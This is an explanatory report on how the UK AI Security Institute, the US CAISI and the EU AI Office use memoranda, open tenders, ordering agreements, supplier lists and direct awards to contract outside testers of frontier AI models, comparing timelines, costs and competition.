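A memorandum of understanding usually creates no legally enforceable duties. If a developer delivers a model late, the institute can complain or publish less favourable findings, but it probably can't claim damages. However, a document called a memorandum can be binding if its terms show that the parties meant it to be.

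A CRADA is firmer than a memorandum because it commits the parties to specific duties on matters such as confidentiality and the ownership of inventions. NIST has warned consortium members that it will take "appropriate action" if their public statements go beyond the wording in the CRADA. But a partner that loses interest can usually withdraw, and NIST can't recover any money because it hasn't paid any.

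The UK government signed similar memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. The OpenAI document says it is voluntary and not legally binding. In December 2025, UK AISI and Google DeepMind agreed a memorandum on safety research, including ways to monitor a model's reasoning. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum with each other in April 2024, and later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A non-binding agreement can therefore still lead to real tests if the developer wants them.

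### When an agency can't accept free work

The Antideficiency Act (31 U.S.C. § 1342) bars U.S. federal officials from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress didn't want agencies to take on work it hadn't funded and then face demands for payment. For example, a volunteer who red-teamed a model for CAISI could later bill the agency for the work.

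GAO interprets the ban as generally allowing an agency to accept free services if the person agrees in writing beforehand not to seek payment, though the agency can't use this method to fill a job whose salary is set by law. A CRADA gives CAISI more certainty because the statute governing CRADAs expressly lets a laboratory accept a partner's staff and services. CAISI should therefore settle the paperwork before the work begins, since an ordinary model release is very unlikely to qualify for the ban's emergency exception.

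### What gets done when nobody is paid

Partners tend to do work that also benefits them. Companies comment on draft standards because they may later have to follow them, and Scale can show DualChem to other customers. Developers get free testing from people with access to classified knowledge.

Work that mainly benefits the government is harder to get for free. DSIT pays Prolific to provide participants for uplift studies, and few companies would donate those participants' time. Expert grading has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the specialists have other jobs and the grading can't wait until they have time. Unpaid work also favours large companies that can spare staff. The CRADA statute requires laboratories to give small firms special consideration, but that doesn't help a small testing firm pay its employees.

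### Are they quick to sign?

Unpaid agreements can be quick to sign. NIST announced a consortium of more than 200 organisations 98 days after inviting members, while DSIT took 181 days to sign one contract with Deloitte. Under the CRADA statute, an agency head who wants a chance to block or change an agreement has at most 30 days to do so after the laboratory's director presents it.

That limit doesn't cover the earlier negotiations, which usually have no public starting date. The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic came ten months after the October 2023 executive order that led to the US institute's creation, but the talks may have taken only a small part of that time. Testing followed quickly after NIST announced the memoranda. Anthropic released one of the jointly tested models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 54 days after the announcement.

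An organisation that applies at the wrong time can wait much longer. NIST's first deadline for joining the consortium was 15 January 2024, and it didn't issue a new general invitation until May 2026. It now accepts letters at any time, but will probably review them only about twice a year, according to PolicyRisk.

An agreement that is signed quickly can still produce work slowly. CAISI and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025 and released the first benchmark about 20 months later. The initial term of Deloitte's £950,000 contract was due to end 18 months after DSIT first advertised the contract, including the time taken by the tender. The comparison isn't exact, because DSIT could extend Deloitte's contract and CAISI was reorganised while Scale was working. But DSIT could hold Deloitte to a schedule, while CAISI had no payment to withhold from Scale.

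## How does an open tender for AI evaluations work?

In an open tender, any eligible supplier can bid, and the buyer chooses the winner by criteria it fixed in advance. DSIT launched an open tender in August 2024 for the chemistry and biology contract, which Deloitte won in February 2025. In 2025 the EU AI Office used a single open tender to look for testers in several areas of AI risk.

### The steps

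The buyer first publishes a notice in an official journal, Find a Tender in the UK or Tenders Electronic Daily (TED) in the EU. This prevents officials from offering the work only to firms they already know. All bidders also need the same information. For the chemistry and biology tender, DSIT provided the documents free through an online portal and warned that anything a bidder learned outside the portal's messaging service had no legal standing.

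Suppliers then get a minimum period to prepare their bids. If a buyer could close a tender after a few days, only a firm with advance warning could compete. The UK rules in force in 2024 required 35 days, or 30 if the buyer accepted electronic bids, and DSIT allowed 31. The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, lowers the minimum to 25 days if bidding is electronic and all the documents are available from the start.

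The buyer scores each bid against the criteria it gave the bidders. This makes it harder to pick a favourite and justify the choice afterwards, but it also limits how far the buyer can change its mind. If a new model had turned out to be unexpectedly good at designing toxins while DSIT was reading the bids, DSIT couldn't simply have awarded extra marks for toxicology. It would have had to raise the matter with the winner later, if the contract was broad enough, or start the tender again.

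The buyer then tells bidders the result and waits before signing the contract, a pause called the standstill. It lasted at least ten days under the UK rules of 2024 and lasts eight working days under the new Act. The Commission must also wait at least ten days. The standstill gives a losing bidder time to go to court before the contract is signed. In the UK, a claim made in time automatically prevents the buyer from signing until the court decides otherwise. After the contract is signed, a losing bidder can usually get only damages.

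The contract binds both sides once they sign it, and the buyer then publishes an award notice with the winner and the price. DSIT published its notice seven days after signing with Deloitte.

### UK AISI's chemistry and biology tender

DSIT wanted the winner of this tender to support uplift studies and help calibrate automated graders, which means checking that a program marks answers as human experts would. It also asked for "compliance evaluations", which presumably measure how often a model complies with harmful requests.

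Bidding took 31 of the 181 days between the notice and the contract. The other 150 ran from the bid deadline on 13 September 2024 to the signature on 10 February 2025. The compulsory standstill took up at most about ten of those days, so DSIT spent some 140 days on scoring, internal approvals and settling the contract, although it had only three bids to assess. It doesn't appear to have explained why this took so long.

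The law required only about 40 days of waiting, 30 for bidding and ten for the standstill. DSIT could have saved far more time by speeding up its own decisions than by avoiding an open competition, though a competition creates some of the decisions that officials have to make and document.

### The EU AI Office's tender

The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, the notice for tender EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, describes the help the AI Office needed from outside testers to monitor compliance and evaluate models under Articles 89 and 92 of the AI Act. The evaluation results could lead the Commission to ask a developer, under Article 93, to restrict a model's availability.

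The Commission divided the tender into six lots, separate contracts for which suppliers could bid individually. Five lots cover one type of risk each, and the contractors have similar tasks:

- They run workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm. The workshops produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, which then guide the choice of tests.
- They build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework.
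- They write a reference procedure and a reporting template, so that assessments of different models follow the same steps.
- They carry out complex evaluations on demand, such as red-teaming and uplift studies.
- They brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents, safeguards and elicitation techniques, which are ways to get the best performance out of a model.

The sixth lot covers technical support for the other evaluations. Its contractor provides software, help with cloud computing and a method for testing models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser.

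The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the total value as €9.08 million while the tender was still being prepared. The values of the individual lots come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by an employee of a company that helps clients bid for EU contracts.

| Lot | Reported value | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | €1.8 million | Consortium led by FAR.AI |
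| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Not identified |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not identified |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead not identified; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risk | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with partners |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08 million | Not identified |

These may not be the final amounts. *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), on the tender website licitatia.ro, listed the call at €9.33 million when bidding opened in July, so the Commission may have added €250,000 by then.

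### The known winners

FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the winning consortium. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors have narrower roles: GovAI works on threat models, Nemesys Insights on weapons threats, and Equistamp on engineering the tests. The contract lasts three years.

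SecureBio will supply existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats those tests don't cover (SecureBio, 2026). It will also compare models' scores with those of human experts. CAISI had already given SecureBio an award for biological evaluations.

SecureBio describes all six organisations as members of the consortium, while FAR.AI separates partners from subcontractors. If something goes wrong, partners in a joint bid normally answer to the Commission for the whole contract, whereas a subcontractor answers to the organisation that hired it.

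The fifth lot covers wider harms to society. SamuelK gave discrimination and threats to free speech as examples. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, announced that it had won the lot on 6 February 2026 in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*. It works with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis Group had already helped the AI Office prepare its first code of practice for general-purpose AI.

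### The EU timetable

The Commission announced the tender before inviting bids. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported it on 2 May, and licitatia.ro dated the call for bids 10 July. Suppliers therefore had at least 69 days to study the six lots and look for partners before the competition opened. Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) gave the deadline as 25 August at 16:00, so suppliers had 46 days to bid, about 50% longer than DSIT had allowed.

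The dates of award and signature are less clear. FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February 2026 and SecureBio the next day, but the Commission could have signed weeks earlier. Technopolis held its inception meeting with the Office in January. Contractors don't normally start work for the Commission before signing a contract, so the Commission had probably signed for the fifth lot by the end of that month. If so, the process took no more than 205 days from the call for bids, or about nine months from the advance notice. The other lots may have different dates.

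At most 159 days passed between the bid deadline and the January meeting, so the Commission chose about as quickly as DSIT, even though it had six competitions to judge. It may have been slower with another AI tender, which covered cancer imaging and electricity grids. According to the listing for *AI for Public Good*, bids for that tender closed on 30 March 2026 and the award is dated 1 October, 185 days later.

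The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, 23 days before bids were due. The Office therefore spent the first months of the new rules without these contractors. This probably did limited harm, because the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later.

### What did openness buy?

An open tender doesn't guarantee many bidders. UK AISI's chemistry and biology tender drew only three bids. When DSIT looked for a cyber and autonomy partner through a list of approved suppliers, it received 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms. The cyber contract was much bigger, which must have attracted more bidders. Also, fewer organisations can write virology questions, grade the answers and arrange laboratory studies. DSIT put all of this work into one contract, so a specialist in chemistry questions had to find partners or not bid.

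The Commission's separate lots made it easier for specialists to compete. FAR.AI could lead on weapons risks and limit its work on manipulation to red-teaming, without offering anything on cyberattacks. The advance notice probably helped consortia too, since six organisations need time to agree on who does what and how to share the money.

SamuelK warned in July 2025 that AI tenders went to "the same standard consultants", who won by default because they understood the paperwork. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the awards partly support his complaint. Deloitte won the British tender, and Technopolis won one of the European lots. But the first European lot went to a group of AI safety specialists led by an organisation only a few years old, so an open competition can bring in new organisations if they find the right partners.

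An open tender may still limit which countries' suppliers can bid. The World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement covered DSIT's tender, so suppliers from member countries, including the United States, had the right to compete. According to SamuelK, eligibility for the EU tender depended on the bidder's country, but this restriction didn't apply to subcontractors. He took this from an AI-generated summary of the tender documents, so it may be inaccurate.

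There is little sign that competition lowered the price. DSIT published an estimate of £950,000 and signed a contract for the same amount. Bidders who know the budget have little reason to ask for much less, though they may compete by offering more questions or better experts for the same money. The Commission's first lot is worth €1.8 million over three years, or €600,000 a year shared among six organisations. That is roughly half of what DSIT agreed to pay Deloitte for a year of work on chemistry and biology alone. But the Commission set its budget before anyone bid, so competition can't explain the difference.

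The legitimacy of an open tender probably matters more to the AI Office than to UK AISI. If the Office restricts a model or fines its developer, the company may challenge the evidence and ask how the Office picked the tester. The Commission can then point to a public notice, criteria fixed in advance and scores for each bid. UK AISI can't fine anyone, so its choice of tester is less likely to end up in court. An open tender doesn't guarantee that the winner's tests are good or that the winner is independent of the AI companies, so the buyer has to check both.

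### What did it cost?

Suppliers bear much of the cost, because they prepare bids without pay and most of them lose. The documents alone can be long. When the European Commission tendered in 2025 for two chatbots to explain its digital laws, the specifications ran to more than 60 pages. SamuelK advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to bid only with a partner, thought those with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and said every bidder needed at least one substantial past project to show. These are one adviser's rules of thumb, but following them would keep many research groups from leading a bid, including some with excellent evaluators.

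A small nonprofit also has to keep its experts available while it waits for the result, which took about five months in DSIT's case. Deloitte can easily give its people other work in the meantime, but a team of five biologists may have to turn down another project or hope the government will accept a later start.

A lengthy tender is less of a burden for the buyer when the contract lasts longer. DSIT spent about six months arranging a 12-month contract. To have a replacement ready through another open tender at the same pace, it would have had to publish the new notice when Deloitte was halfway through the first year. The Commission's tender took about as long but covered three years of work. Its contractors also provide evaluations on demand, so the AI Office can request a red-teaming exercise in 2027 or 2028 without another tender, as long as the request fits the contract and money remains.

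## How do pre-arranged supplier agreements provide testing on call?

An agency that tests new models all year can't run a six-month tender for every job, so it can split the purchase into two steps. First it checks a group of suppliers and settles general terms such as liability, security and confidentiality. Then it places an order for each job, agreeing only on the task, the price and the dates.

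Much of a contract can be ready in advance. DSIT's December 2024 order form with Faculty, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), adopted 19 schedules from a standard set, on subjects from insurance to staff transfers. The terms specific to the deal were fairly short. The work would last three months, with an option for three more, and DSIT would pay monthly at agreed rates. Faculty would cover computing costs up to a limit, and DSIT would pay anything above it.

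### What the buyer promises

American and British law provide for four main types of pre-arranged supplier agreement. They differ in what the buyer commits to, whether new suppliers can join later, and how much competition each order still needs.

A basic ordering agreement (BOA) commits the buyer to the least, because it isn't a contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Basic ordering agreements*, an agency can use one when it expects to buy a type of service many times but doesn't yet know the quantities or prices. The agency can't promise the supplier any orders or use the agreement to restrict competition. Before each order, the contracting officer has to seek competition and get any necessary approvals as if the BOA didn't exist. So the BOA mainly saves time on negotiating clauses.

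The supplier usually can't start work until the price is settled. It can start earlier if the order sets a ceiling price and either the BOA has a procedure for agreeing the price early in the work or the need is unusually urgent. CAISI could use this exception to have testers start on a new model before it had agreed the final price.

An indefinite-delivery contract is binding from the start. In one common version, the indefinite-quantity contract, the agency must buy a stated minimum that is more than a token amount, and the contractor must supply whatever else the agency orders, up to a maximum. The government recently rewrote these rules in its *FAR Overhaul*, and GSA's version is dated 29 September 2025 (GSA, 2025). If several companies hold the contract, each must get a fair opportunity to compete for an order, but the contracting officer doesn't need a scoring plan and can listen to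 oral presentations instead of reading long proposals. A company that loses an order from a civilian agency can protest only if the order is worth more than $10 million or exceeds the contract's scope, period or maximum value.

Under a British framework agreement, the buyer usually doesn't have to order anything. For each order, it can run a short competition among the selected suppliers or, if the framework explains how to choose, pick one directly. Suppliers that missed the original competition normally have to wait for the next framework. The Procurement Act 2023 also allows open frameworks, which the buyer has to reopen to new suppliers at intervals, with the first reopening within three years.

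*The Public Contracts Regulations 2015* required a dynamic purchasing system (DPS) to stay open throughout its life to any supplier that met its criteria. The operator can't limit the number of suppliers and normally has ten working days to assess an application, according to FELP's *Dynamic purchasing systems*, a guide for further-education colleges. For each order, the buyer has to invite every supplier in the relevant category to bid.

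| Agreement | What the buyer promises | Who can join later | Competition for each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ordering agreement | No orders | Nobody has a right to join, but outsiders can still compete for orders | Required under the ordinary rules, with their usual exceptions |
| Indefinite-quantity contract | A minimum purchase | New companies, if the contract provides for them | Among the companies that hold the contract, with some exceptions |
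| Framework agreement | Usually no orders | Nobody, unless it is an open framework | Among the framework's suppliers, though some frameworks allow direct orders |
| Dynamic purchasing system | No orders | Any supplier that meets the criteria | Among all suppliers in the category |

### CAISI's chemistry and biology agreements

CAISI was testing frontier models before their release and wanted outside companies that could develop chemistry and biology evaluations as needed, so it chose BOAs for this work. NIST, which does CAISI's buying, published the first notice on 2 April 2025 (NIST, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, 2025). It expected to release the full request for quotations about a week later but did not do so until 22 April.

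NIST moved the deadline twice. The original date, 23 April, would have left suppliers one day to read the request, so NIST changed it to 9 May. By 6 May, NIST had issued three amendments to answer suppliers' questions. On 29 May, almost three weeks after the deadline had passed, NIST issued a fourth that changed the statement of work and the bidding instructions and extended the deadline to 17 June. Suppliers therefore had 56 days from the full request, but only 19 from the revised statement of work.

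On 14 August NIST signed BOAs with five organisations:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a large nonprofit research organisation in Ohio.
- Deloitte Consulting, part of the same international network as the firm that won UK AISI's chemistry and biology work.
- Frontier Design Group, a consultancy in Virginia.
- SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that later joined the EU consortium on weapons risks.
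- Signature Science, a scientific consultancy in Texas that belongs to the Southwest Research Institute.

The agreements came 134 days after the first notice and 58 days after the final deadline. NIST had also warned bidders that it still needed approvals under a government cost-efficiency order before it could sign. The agreements ran for one year from 18 August 2025, with four one-year options, so they could last until August 2030.

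NIST gave a "total agreement ceiling" of $3 million. The wording suggests that all five organisations share it, but Federal Compass, a contract-tracking company, lists $3 million for SecureBio's agreement alone in *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. If each organisation has its own ceiling, CAISI could spend up to $15 million. If they share one, it could spend an average of $600,000 a year over five years, much less than the £950,000 that DSIT agreed to pay Deloitte for one year of similar work. In either case, NIST doesn't have to spend any of the money.

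The agreements could cover different kinds of work. Signature Science (2025) offers laboratory uplift studies and red-teaming by specialists in chemical and biological threats, who look for dangerous information that people couldn't easily find elsewhere. The specialists also correct scientific errors in the model's answers, which matters because a detailed recipe is less dangerous if it doesn't work. NIST may not have ordered any of these services.

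The only known order went to SecureBio. It was worth about $332,000 and took effect on 17 October 2025, according to Federal Compass. That was 64 days after NIST signed the agreements and 198 days after its first notice. Deloitte's open tender for UK AISI took 181 days from notice to signature, so the BOAs were no faster for the first job. CAISI would benefit on later orders because it would already have agreed most of the terms.

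It is unclear whether CAISI has had that benefit. NIST doesn't appear to have published any later order or announced whether it used the first option when the initial year ended on 17 August 2026, and Federal Compass compiled its record before then. If NIST let the agreements lapse after a single order, an ordinary contract with SecureBio would have been simpler. CAISI still needs this kind of work. On 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's new name, listed chemical and biological benchmarks among its activities, but none of its six teams was hiring.

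### A cyber order under an existing contract

CAISI could use an indefinite-delivery contract that NIST already had for cybersecurity and privacy support for its cyber tests. In September 2025, NIST used the contract to order evaluation tasks for frontier models from Analygence, a Maryland company. The order was worth up to $2,095,338 and ran for a year from 1 September, according to *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* (2025), a record from HigherGov, another contract-tracking company. NIST had committed $813,700 of that when HigherGov compiled the record.

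NIST pays Analygence for hours worked, so it is buying people's time more than a fixed number of test questions. HigherGov estimates that the order pays for an average of 13 full-time staff. Hourly payment suits exploratory work, since nobody knows in advance how long it will take to build a hacking task that the best models can't solve. CAISI can probably also move staff between tasks as models improve, without a new order. But a company paid by the hour doesn't earn more by working efficiently, so federal rules require the government to supervise such contracts, which takes time from CAISI's own experts.

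NIST reserved the order for small businesses and received two bids. Under the current rules for an order of this size, an agency must notify every contract holder that offers the service but can choose the winner without formal scoring. The order is well below the $10 million threshold for protests, so to protest, the losing bidder would have had to argue that evaluating AI models fell outside a cybersecurity contract, or that the order exceeded the contract's limits on time or value.

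The public record doesn't show when NIST invited bids, so this order's lead time can't be compared with that of the BOAs. Using an existing contract must have saved NIST the work of choosing a new group of suppliers.

### The British AI list

UK AISI places many of its orders through RM6200, a dynamic purchasing system (DPS) for artificial intelligence that is open to the whole public sector. The Crown Commercial Service (2020) first advertised it in August 2020 with an estimated value of £200 million. Crown Commercial Service (2023) later doubled that estimate to £400 million. The Crown Commercial Service became the Government Commercial Agency (GCA) on 1 April 2026.

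GCA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains how to place an order. The buyer picks filters that describe what it needs, and the system lists every supplier that matches all of them. The buyer then invites those suppliers to compete, using its own specification and scoring criteria. The list is valid for only two working days, because new suppliers may join at any time, and a buyer who leaves out an eligible supplier could break procurement law.

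This process can be much faster than an open tender. The 2015 regulations allow as few as ten days for bids and don't require a standstill before the buyer signs an order. For Deloitte's open tender, the legal minimum for bidding and standstill together was about 40 days. The buyer still has to write a specification and assess the bids, so the whole process realistically takes longer than ten days.

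RM6200 still runs under the 2015 regulations, although the government has revoked them. The Procurement Act 2023 replaces DPSs with dynamic markets, as the law firm Anthony Collins described when the Act was still a bill, but existing systems can continue for a transitional period. Heard's *Dynamic purchasing systems and below threshold contracts* gave 27 October 2028 as the latest date they could run to, assuming the Act would take effect in October 2024. It took effect in February 2025, so the final date presumably moved too. GCA extended RM6200 to November 2026, and then to 23 February 2029. Orders can last up to four years, so UK AISI could still be using RM6200 suppliers in the early 2030s.

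The regulations allowed a DPS for "commonly used purchases" that are generally available on the market. Chatbots and data analysis fit that description better than studies of whether AI can help people make pathogens, but DSIT seems to have treated UK AISI's research as close enough to the AI services that the list covers.

### What UK AISI has ordered

At least five of UK AISI's orders for research and testing came through a dynamic purchasing system. DSIT didn't name the system in its notices for Faculty and RAND Europe, but the other orders used RM6200.

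| Supplier | Work | Bids | Bid deadline | Award | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | 4 | Unknown | 2 July 2024 | £400,000 |
| Faculty | Threat models of AI safeguards | Unknown | 16 September 2024 | 16 October 2024 | £298,630 |
| Rethink Priorities | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities | 18 | Unknown | 1 July 2025 | Up to £5 million |
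| Prolific | Study participants | 2 | Unknown | 21 August 2025 | £5 million |
| RAND Europe | Ways to monitor AI risks to critical infrastructure | Unknown | 5 December 2025 | 19 December 2025 | £348,959 |

DSIT decided quickly in the two cases with published deadlines. DSIT (2024) chose Faculty 30 days after bidding closed, with work due to start 26 days later. DSIT (2026) chose RAND Europe after 14 days, with work due to start on 5 January, 31 days after the deadline. An order that appears to have paid for the Evaluation Sourcing Fund started 12 days after DSIT's bid deadline. In the open tender that Deloitte won, DSIT took 150 days after the deadline to sign the contract.

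The list probably explains only part of the difference. The Faculty and RAND Europe orders were each worth about a third as much as Deloitte's contract, and neither involved laboratory work. DSIT may also have learned from its earlier purchases. But DSIT could rely on standard terms for these orders, so it had less to negotiate after choosing a winner.

The published records can also make one order look like two. DSIT published the Faculty award twice on 13 November 2024, first in *Frontier AI Safeguards Threat Modelling Partnership* (2024) and then in a replacement notice. Both notices have the same tender number and price, so they describe one order. The top estimate rose from £600,000 in the first notice to £900,000 in the second, although the award was still £298,630. DSIT removed the reference number and start date from the December 2024 order form with Faculty before publishing it,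 so the form may cover the same work or something else.

DSIT titled the award notice for the Prolific order "5000000", apparently because someone typed the price into the wrong box. Anyone searching titles for AI testing would therefore miss the order, one of UK AISI's largest purchases.

UK AISI's larger orders give it more flexibility than the list itself, which requires a separate competition for each small order. DSIT initially estimated the Rethink Priorities order at £2.5 million but set its total value at £5 million, which leaves room for work that UK AISI hadn't planned when it signed. The Prolific order covers dozens of studies of very different sizes, and UK AISI can presumably request the next one without inviting bids again.

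### The framework that hasn't appeared

In January 2025, DSIT proposed a framework called Frontier AI Research Services, which would have given UK AISI its own list of suppliers. DSIT estimated the framework's value at £19.5 million over three years, an average of £6.5 million a year. It planned a supplier meeting for February to explain the proposal, ask for suggestions and tell companies how to sell to the institute.

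DSIT expected to publish the tender notice on 1 May 2025. It doesn't appear to have published that notice or awarded the framework, and it hasn't publicly explained why.

DSIT bought some of the same services through RM6200. Two months after the planned tender date, it signed the order with Rethink Priorities for research on cyber and autonomous capabilities. The order with Prolific for study participants followed in August. The two orders are together worth up to £10 million, about half of the planned framework's estimated value, and cover three of its nine areas. DSIT may have decided that it no longer needed a separate framework, or it may have postponed the plan for other reasons and used RM6200 in the meantime.

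GCA's extension of RM6200 to 2029 made the framework less necessary, but it can't explain why DSIT missed the May date, because GCA didn't announce the extension until November. In the spring of 2025, RM6200 was still due to end in November 2026, so UK AISI had good reason to want a replacement.

A specialist framework would still have let DSIT assess suppliers on their ability to test frontier models, which a general AI list can't do well. DSIT also planned to include security terms for Official-Sensitive material, so suppliers wouldn't have had to negotiate them for every order. The main disadvantage is that an ordinary framework would have closed its supplier list for three years.

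### Do supplier lists go out of date?

AI testing is a young field, and the best team for a job in 2027 may not exist yet. A supplier list could therefore save time but send work to established companies that happened to apply while it was open. This problem is more serious under some types of agreement than others.

The problem is probably worst with an indefinite-delivery contract. NIST chose the companies on its cybersecurity contract to provide general cyber and privacy support, presumably without asking whether they could test frontier models. It also reserved the Analygence order for small businesses, which excluded nonprofits because federal rules require a small business to be organised for profit. Only two companies bid. A specialist outside the contract could perhaps have worked as a subcontractor, but HigherGov lists no subcontracts for the order.

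The rewritten federal rules partly solve this problem. An agency can hold open seasons in which new companies join a contract, and it can remove companies that perform badly or rarely compete. If the contract lets the agency place orders for more than five years, the agency has to allow new companies to join unless the contracting officer records a reason not to. Five years is a long time in AI; a contract of that length signed in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, would still be running today.

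BOAs should, in principle, exclude fewer suppliers, because NIST can't use them to restrict competition. A new company should therefore be able to compete for an order without holding a BOA. But it would have to find out about the order first, and a contracting officer in a hurry may consider only CAISI's five existing suppliers. Their BOAs could remain in force until 2030, and the compulsory annual review covers the agreements' terms, not who holds them. It isn't publicly known how many organisations competed for SecureBio's order.

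The objection is much weaker for RM6200, which is always open to new suppliers. The software company PDMS (2025) joined almost five years after the Crown Commercial Service first advertised the list. Most of the bids for the cyber and autonomy order came from small and medium-sized firms, and one of those firms won it. DSIT received four bids when it ordered chemistry and biology benchmarks through the list, one more than in its later open tender for similar work. These are only a few cases, but they don't suggest that using the list reduced competition.

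A new specialist could still miss out because it didn't know to join the list. GCA describes the list as a source of AI applications, data analysis, chatbots and medical software, so a group of virologists who write test questions might not think to apply. DSIT doesn't have to advertise an order publicly before inviting bids from the list. Even if the virologists heard about an order on the first day, GCA could take ten working days to assess their application, and bidding might have closed by then.

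Suppliers that already work with UK AISI don't have this problem. Faculty received a £1,054,475 direct award from DSIT in January 2024 (DSIT, 2024), months before it won the safeguards order. Experience with the institute's work is a legitimate advantage, and the earlier award doesn't mean that DSIT favoured Faculty. But on the December order form DSIT wrote "not applicable" where it should have named the filter category, so outsiders can't tell from the form which suppliers it considered.

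DSIT could reduce the problem by publishing a short list of planned orders a month or two in advance. Specialists would then have time to join RM6200 before the invitations went out, and UK AISI could still use the faster process. DSIT gave suppliers this kind of early warning for the £19.5 million framework.

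## When can an institute choose a tester without competition?

DSIT can also hire a tester without a competition. It has done so several times for UK AISI, and one company started work 17 days after the award. The law allows this only for a good reason, usually that nobody else can do the work or that the need is urgent.

### The British grounds

UK AISI's early direct awards came under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. Regulation 32 let a department approach a single supplier if competition was absent for technical reasons and no reasonable alternative existed. The department couldn't cause the lack of competition by writing an artificially narrow specification.

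The Procurement Act 2023 keeps most of the old grounds, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) pointed out. Under the government's *Guidance* on direct awards, updated in March 2026, a department can cite technical reasons if, for example, only one supplier has the know-how or tools to modify custom-built equipment. An AI equivalent might be a company with the only working simulator for a certain kind of cyberattack. If another company could build one in time at a similar cost, the department would probably have a reasonable alternative and need to hold a competition.

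Another ground covers prototypes, which could suit an institute that often needs tests nobody has written before. The department can ask one supplier to develop a novel service, but only for the early stages of design and development. UK AISI could probably use this ground to try out a new way of measuring whether a model hides its abilities, but it couldn't then buy the finished test for every later model this way.

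A department can also return to an existing supplier if switching would leave it with incompatible services and disproportionate technical difficulties. After a competition, it can give the winner similar work directly for about five years if it announced this intention in the original tender documents. This second option, which the government explains in *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards*, isn't available for orders under a framework. UK AISI buys much of its outside work through RM6200, which still follows the 2015 regulations, so it would probably have to run a new competition under the Act to use this option.

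UK AISI would find it hard to use urgency as a ground for skipping competition, even when a model is about to come out. The urgency has to be extreme, and the department must not have caused it or been able to foresee it. Developers release models so often that a testing institute can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. The department must also show that even a shortened tender would take too long, and the *Procurement Act 2023* allows as little as ten days for bids in urgent cases.

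An institute might meet this condition if a developer discovered, days before a release, that its model could do something dangerous that nobody had expected. Even then, the contract could cover only the tests needed for that emergency. Ministers can also make regulations that allow direct awards to protect life or public safety, including in foreseeable emergencies, but the government expects to use this power rarely.

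A department doesn't need any of these grounds to award a small contract. The Act's threshold for most central government contracts was originally £138,760, so a department could buy a few weeks of a specialist's time without following the full rules.

### Notices and the standstill

Under the 2015 regulations, a department could announce a direct award in advance but didn't have to. The Act makes this compulsory in nearly all cases. The department publishes a transparency notice with its reasons, then a contract award notice. Separate *Guidance* says the standstill of eight working days then usually applies. Freshfields' *The Procurement Act 2023* notes exceptions to the standstill, and urgent awards are the most relevant here. Within 30 days of signing, the department must publish a third notice with the contract's details.

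The transparency notice also protects the buyer, because publishing it early starts the period for rivals' claims sooner. That period is 30 days, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a Nutshell*.

But the Act sets no minimum gap between the transparency notice and the award notice. In January 2026 DSIT awarded the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, £10.5 million over four years to run a Centre for AI Measurement. The centre will help develop tools for testing AI, especially highly capable systems. Records on Find a Tender (2026) show that DSIT published the two notices 31 minutes apart, so other laboratories had no real chance to change DSIT's mind before the decision. They could still challenge the award during the standstill before signing. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) gives the earliest signing date as 19 January, 12 days after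 the first notice.

The Act cuts its usual 25-day minimum for electronic bids to ten days if the department has given enough advance notice, so a well-planned competition would add only ten days to the legal minimum for a direct award. Not having to write scoring criteria and assess rival bids saves more time than that. In Deloitte's open tender, most of the time passed after bidding had closed.

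### The American exceptions

US agencies have similar exceptions under the Competition in Contracting Act. The recent rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation reorganised and shortened the rules, but it couldn't remove the exceptions, because Congress put them in the statute.

CAISI could use the first exception if only one responsible source, meaning a supplier able to carry out the contract properly, could provide the service and no other service would meet CAISI's needs. NIST would normally have to announce the planned award and consider any other company that responded. A tester can also qualify by sending the agency its own research proposal, if the idea is unique and innovative and doesn't resemble work the agency is about to put out to competition. This could help a small nonprofit with a new method, which might otherwise have to wait for CAISI to request similar work.

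The second exception covers "unusual and compelling urgency", when delay would seriously injure the government. The agency must still approach as many companies as practicable, and the contract normally can't last more than a year. An agency can't use either exception to make up for poor planning. It must also write a justification, get it approved and publish it, usually within 14 days of the award, or 30 days in urgent cases.

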